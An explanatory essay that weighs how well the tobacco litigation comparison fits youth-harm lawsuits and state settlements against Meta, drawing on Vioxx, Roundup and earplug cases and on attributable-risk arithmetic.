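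Internal documents are the best argument for the comparison with tobacco. A 1984 paper at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds described young adults as the only source of "replacement smokers". K.G.M.'s jury saw similar messages from Meta about tweens. Companies in both industries had a commercial reason to attract people early, and their own words made it harder to claim that nobody had thought about the risks.

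The settlements with the states are alike too. The 1998 tobacco agreement restricted marketing to young people, including the use of cartoon characters, and Meta has agreed to restrict features for teenagers. Both settlements also address competitors. States passed laws requiring cigarette makers that stayed out of the tobacco agreement to set aside money for future claims, so that they couldn't undercut those that joined. Meta's agreement uses extra payments to encourage YouTube and TikTok to accept similar terms.

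In 2021, Instagram's Adam Mosseri rejected the comparison with cigarettes and compared social media to cars instead, which he said kill people but create more value than they destroy. He has an obvious interest in that view, and his example doesn't entirely help Meta, since carmakers have to fit seat belts and can be sued over dangerous designs. But many teenagers use Instagram to keep in touch with friends or to find people with the same illness or hobby, and it's difficult to name a comparable benefit of smoking.

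The science is a bigger problem for the comparison. Smokers are about 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. If smoking multiplies the risk by 15, about 14 of every 15 lung cancers among smokers (93%) wouldn't have happened without it. The general formula is (*r* − 1) / *r*, where *r* is the factor by which an exposure multiplies the risk.

Xiao and colleagues linked addictive use to a doubled risk of suicidal behaviour. Even if the apps caused the whole difference, they would account for (2 − 1) / 2, or 50%, of the cases among children with addictive use. For any one child, the behaviour would be about as likely as not to have happened anyway, so the child's lawyer starts from a much weaker position than a smoker's lawyer.

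Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found a still weaker link in 2019. In their data on more than 350,000 teenagers, digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. The study covered all screen use, and an average can hide serious harm to a minority, so it doesn't show that K.G.M. was unharmed. But it suggests that social media is unlikely to be as dangerous to its typical user as cigarettes are.

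Vioxx and Roundup are closer matches on this point. Heart attacks and lymphoma have many causes, as depression does, and people who never took the drug or used the weedkiller also get them. That left room for disagreement, and juries reached different verdicts.

A social media feed also has no equivalent of nicotine. Cigarettes of a given brand are all much the same, but every teenager sees a different Instagram, and the company keeps changing it. Nicotine is addictive whatever the packaging, while a feed of nothing but drying paint, Mike Masnick's example, would not be. However, platforms have records of what a user did, whereas a smoker has to remember how many packs she bought 20 years ago.

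None of the four earlier industries could argue that its product was speech. Bayer won because of a federal pesticide law, which Congress could amend, but a First Amendment defeat for the social media plaintiffs would be harder to undo.

Merck had withdrawn Vioxx before the first trial, and 3M had stopped selling the earplugs, but Instagram gains new young users every day, so nobody can count all the future plaintiffs. Roundup is the better model because it is still on sale to farmers. Bayer (2026) explains that its settlement covers people exposed before the deal who receive a diagnosis within 16 years of its taking effect, but not people first exposed later. Gerson Smoger, a lawyer, objected that future patients would give up any chance of punitive damages while the product stayed on the market.

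Cigarettes stayed on sale too, but the tobacco companies could pass the cost of their settlement on to smokers. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as the states signed. Meta can't easily do that because its apps are free. It would have to charge advertisers more or accept a lower profit, and time limits for teenagers leave it with fewer advertisements to sell.

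The tobacco comparison therefore fits the companies' conduct and the states' settlements quite well, but it fits a teenager's attempt to prove what made her ill much less well. It also gives her little reason to expect the states' deal to lead to a settlement for her. The 1998 tobacco settlement left smokers to bring their own claims, as Meta's leaves young users to bring theirs. In 2006 Florida's Supreme Court threw out a $145 billion punitive award to a class of smokers but let them rely on some of the jury's findings in individual suits. Thousands sued, and Florida juries were still hearing their cases more than 20 years after the states had settled.
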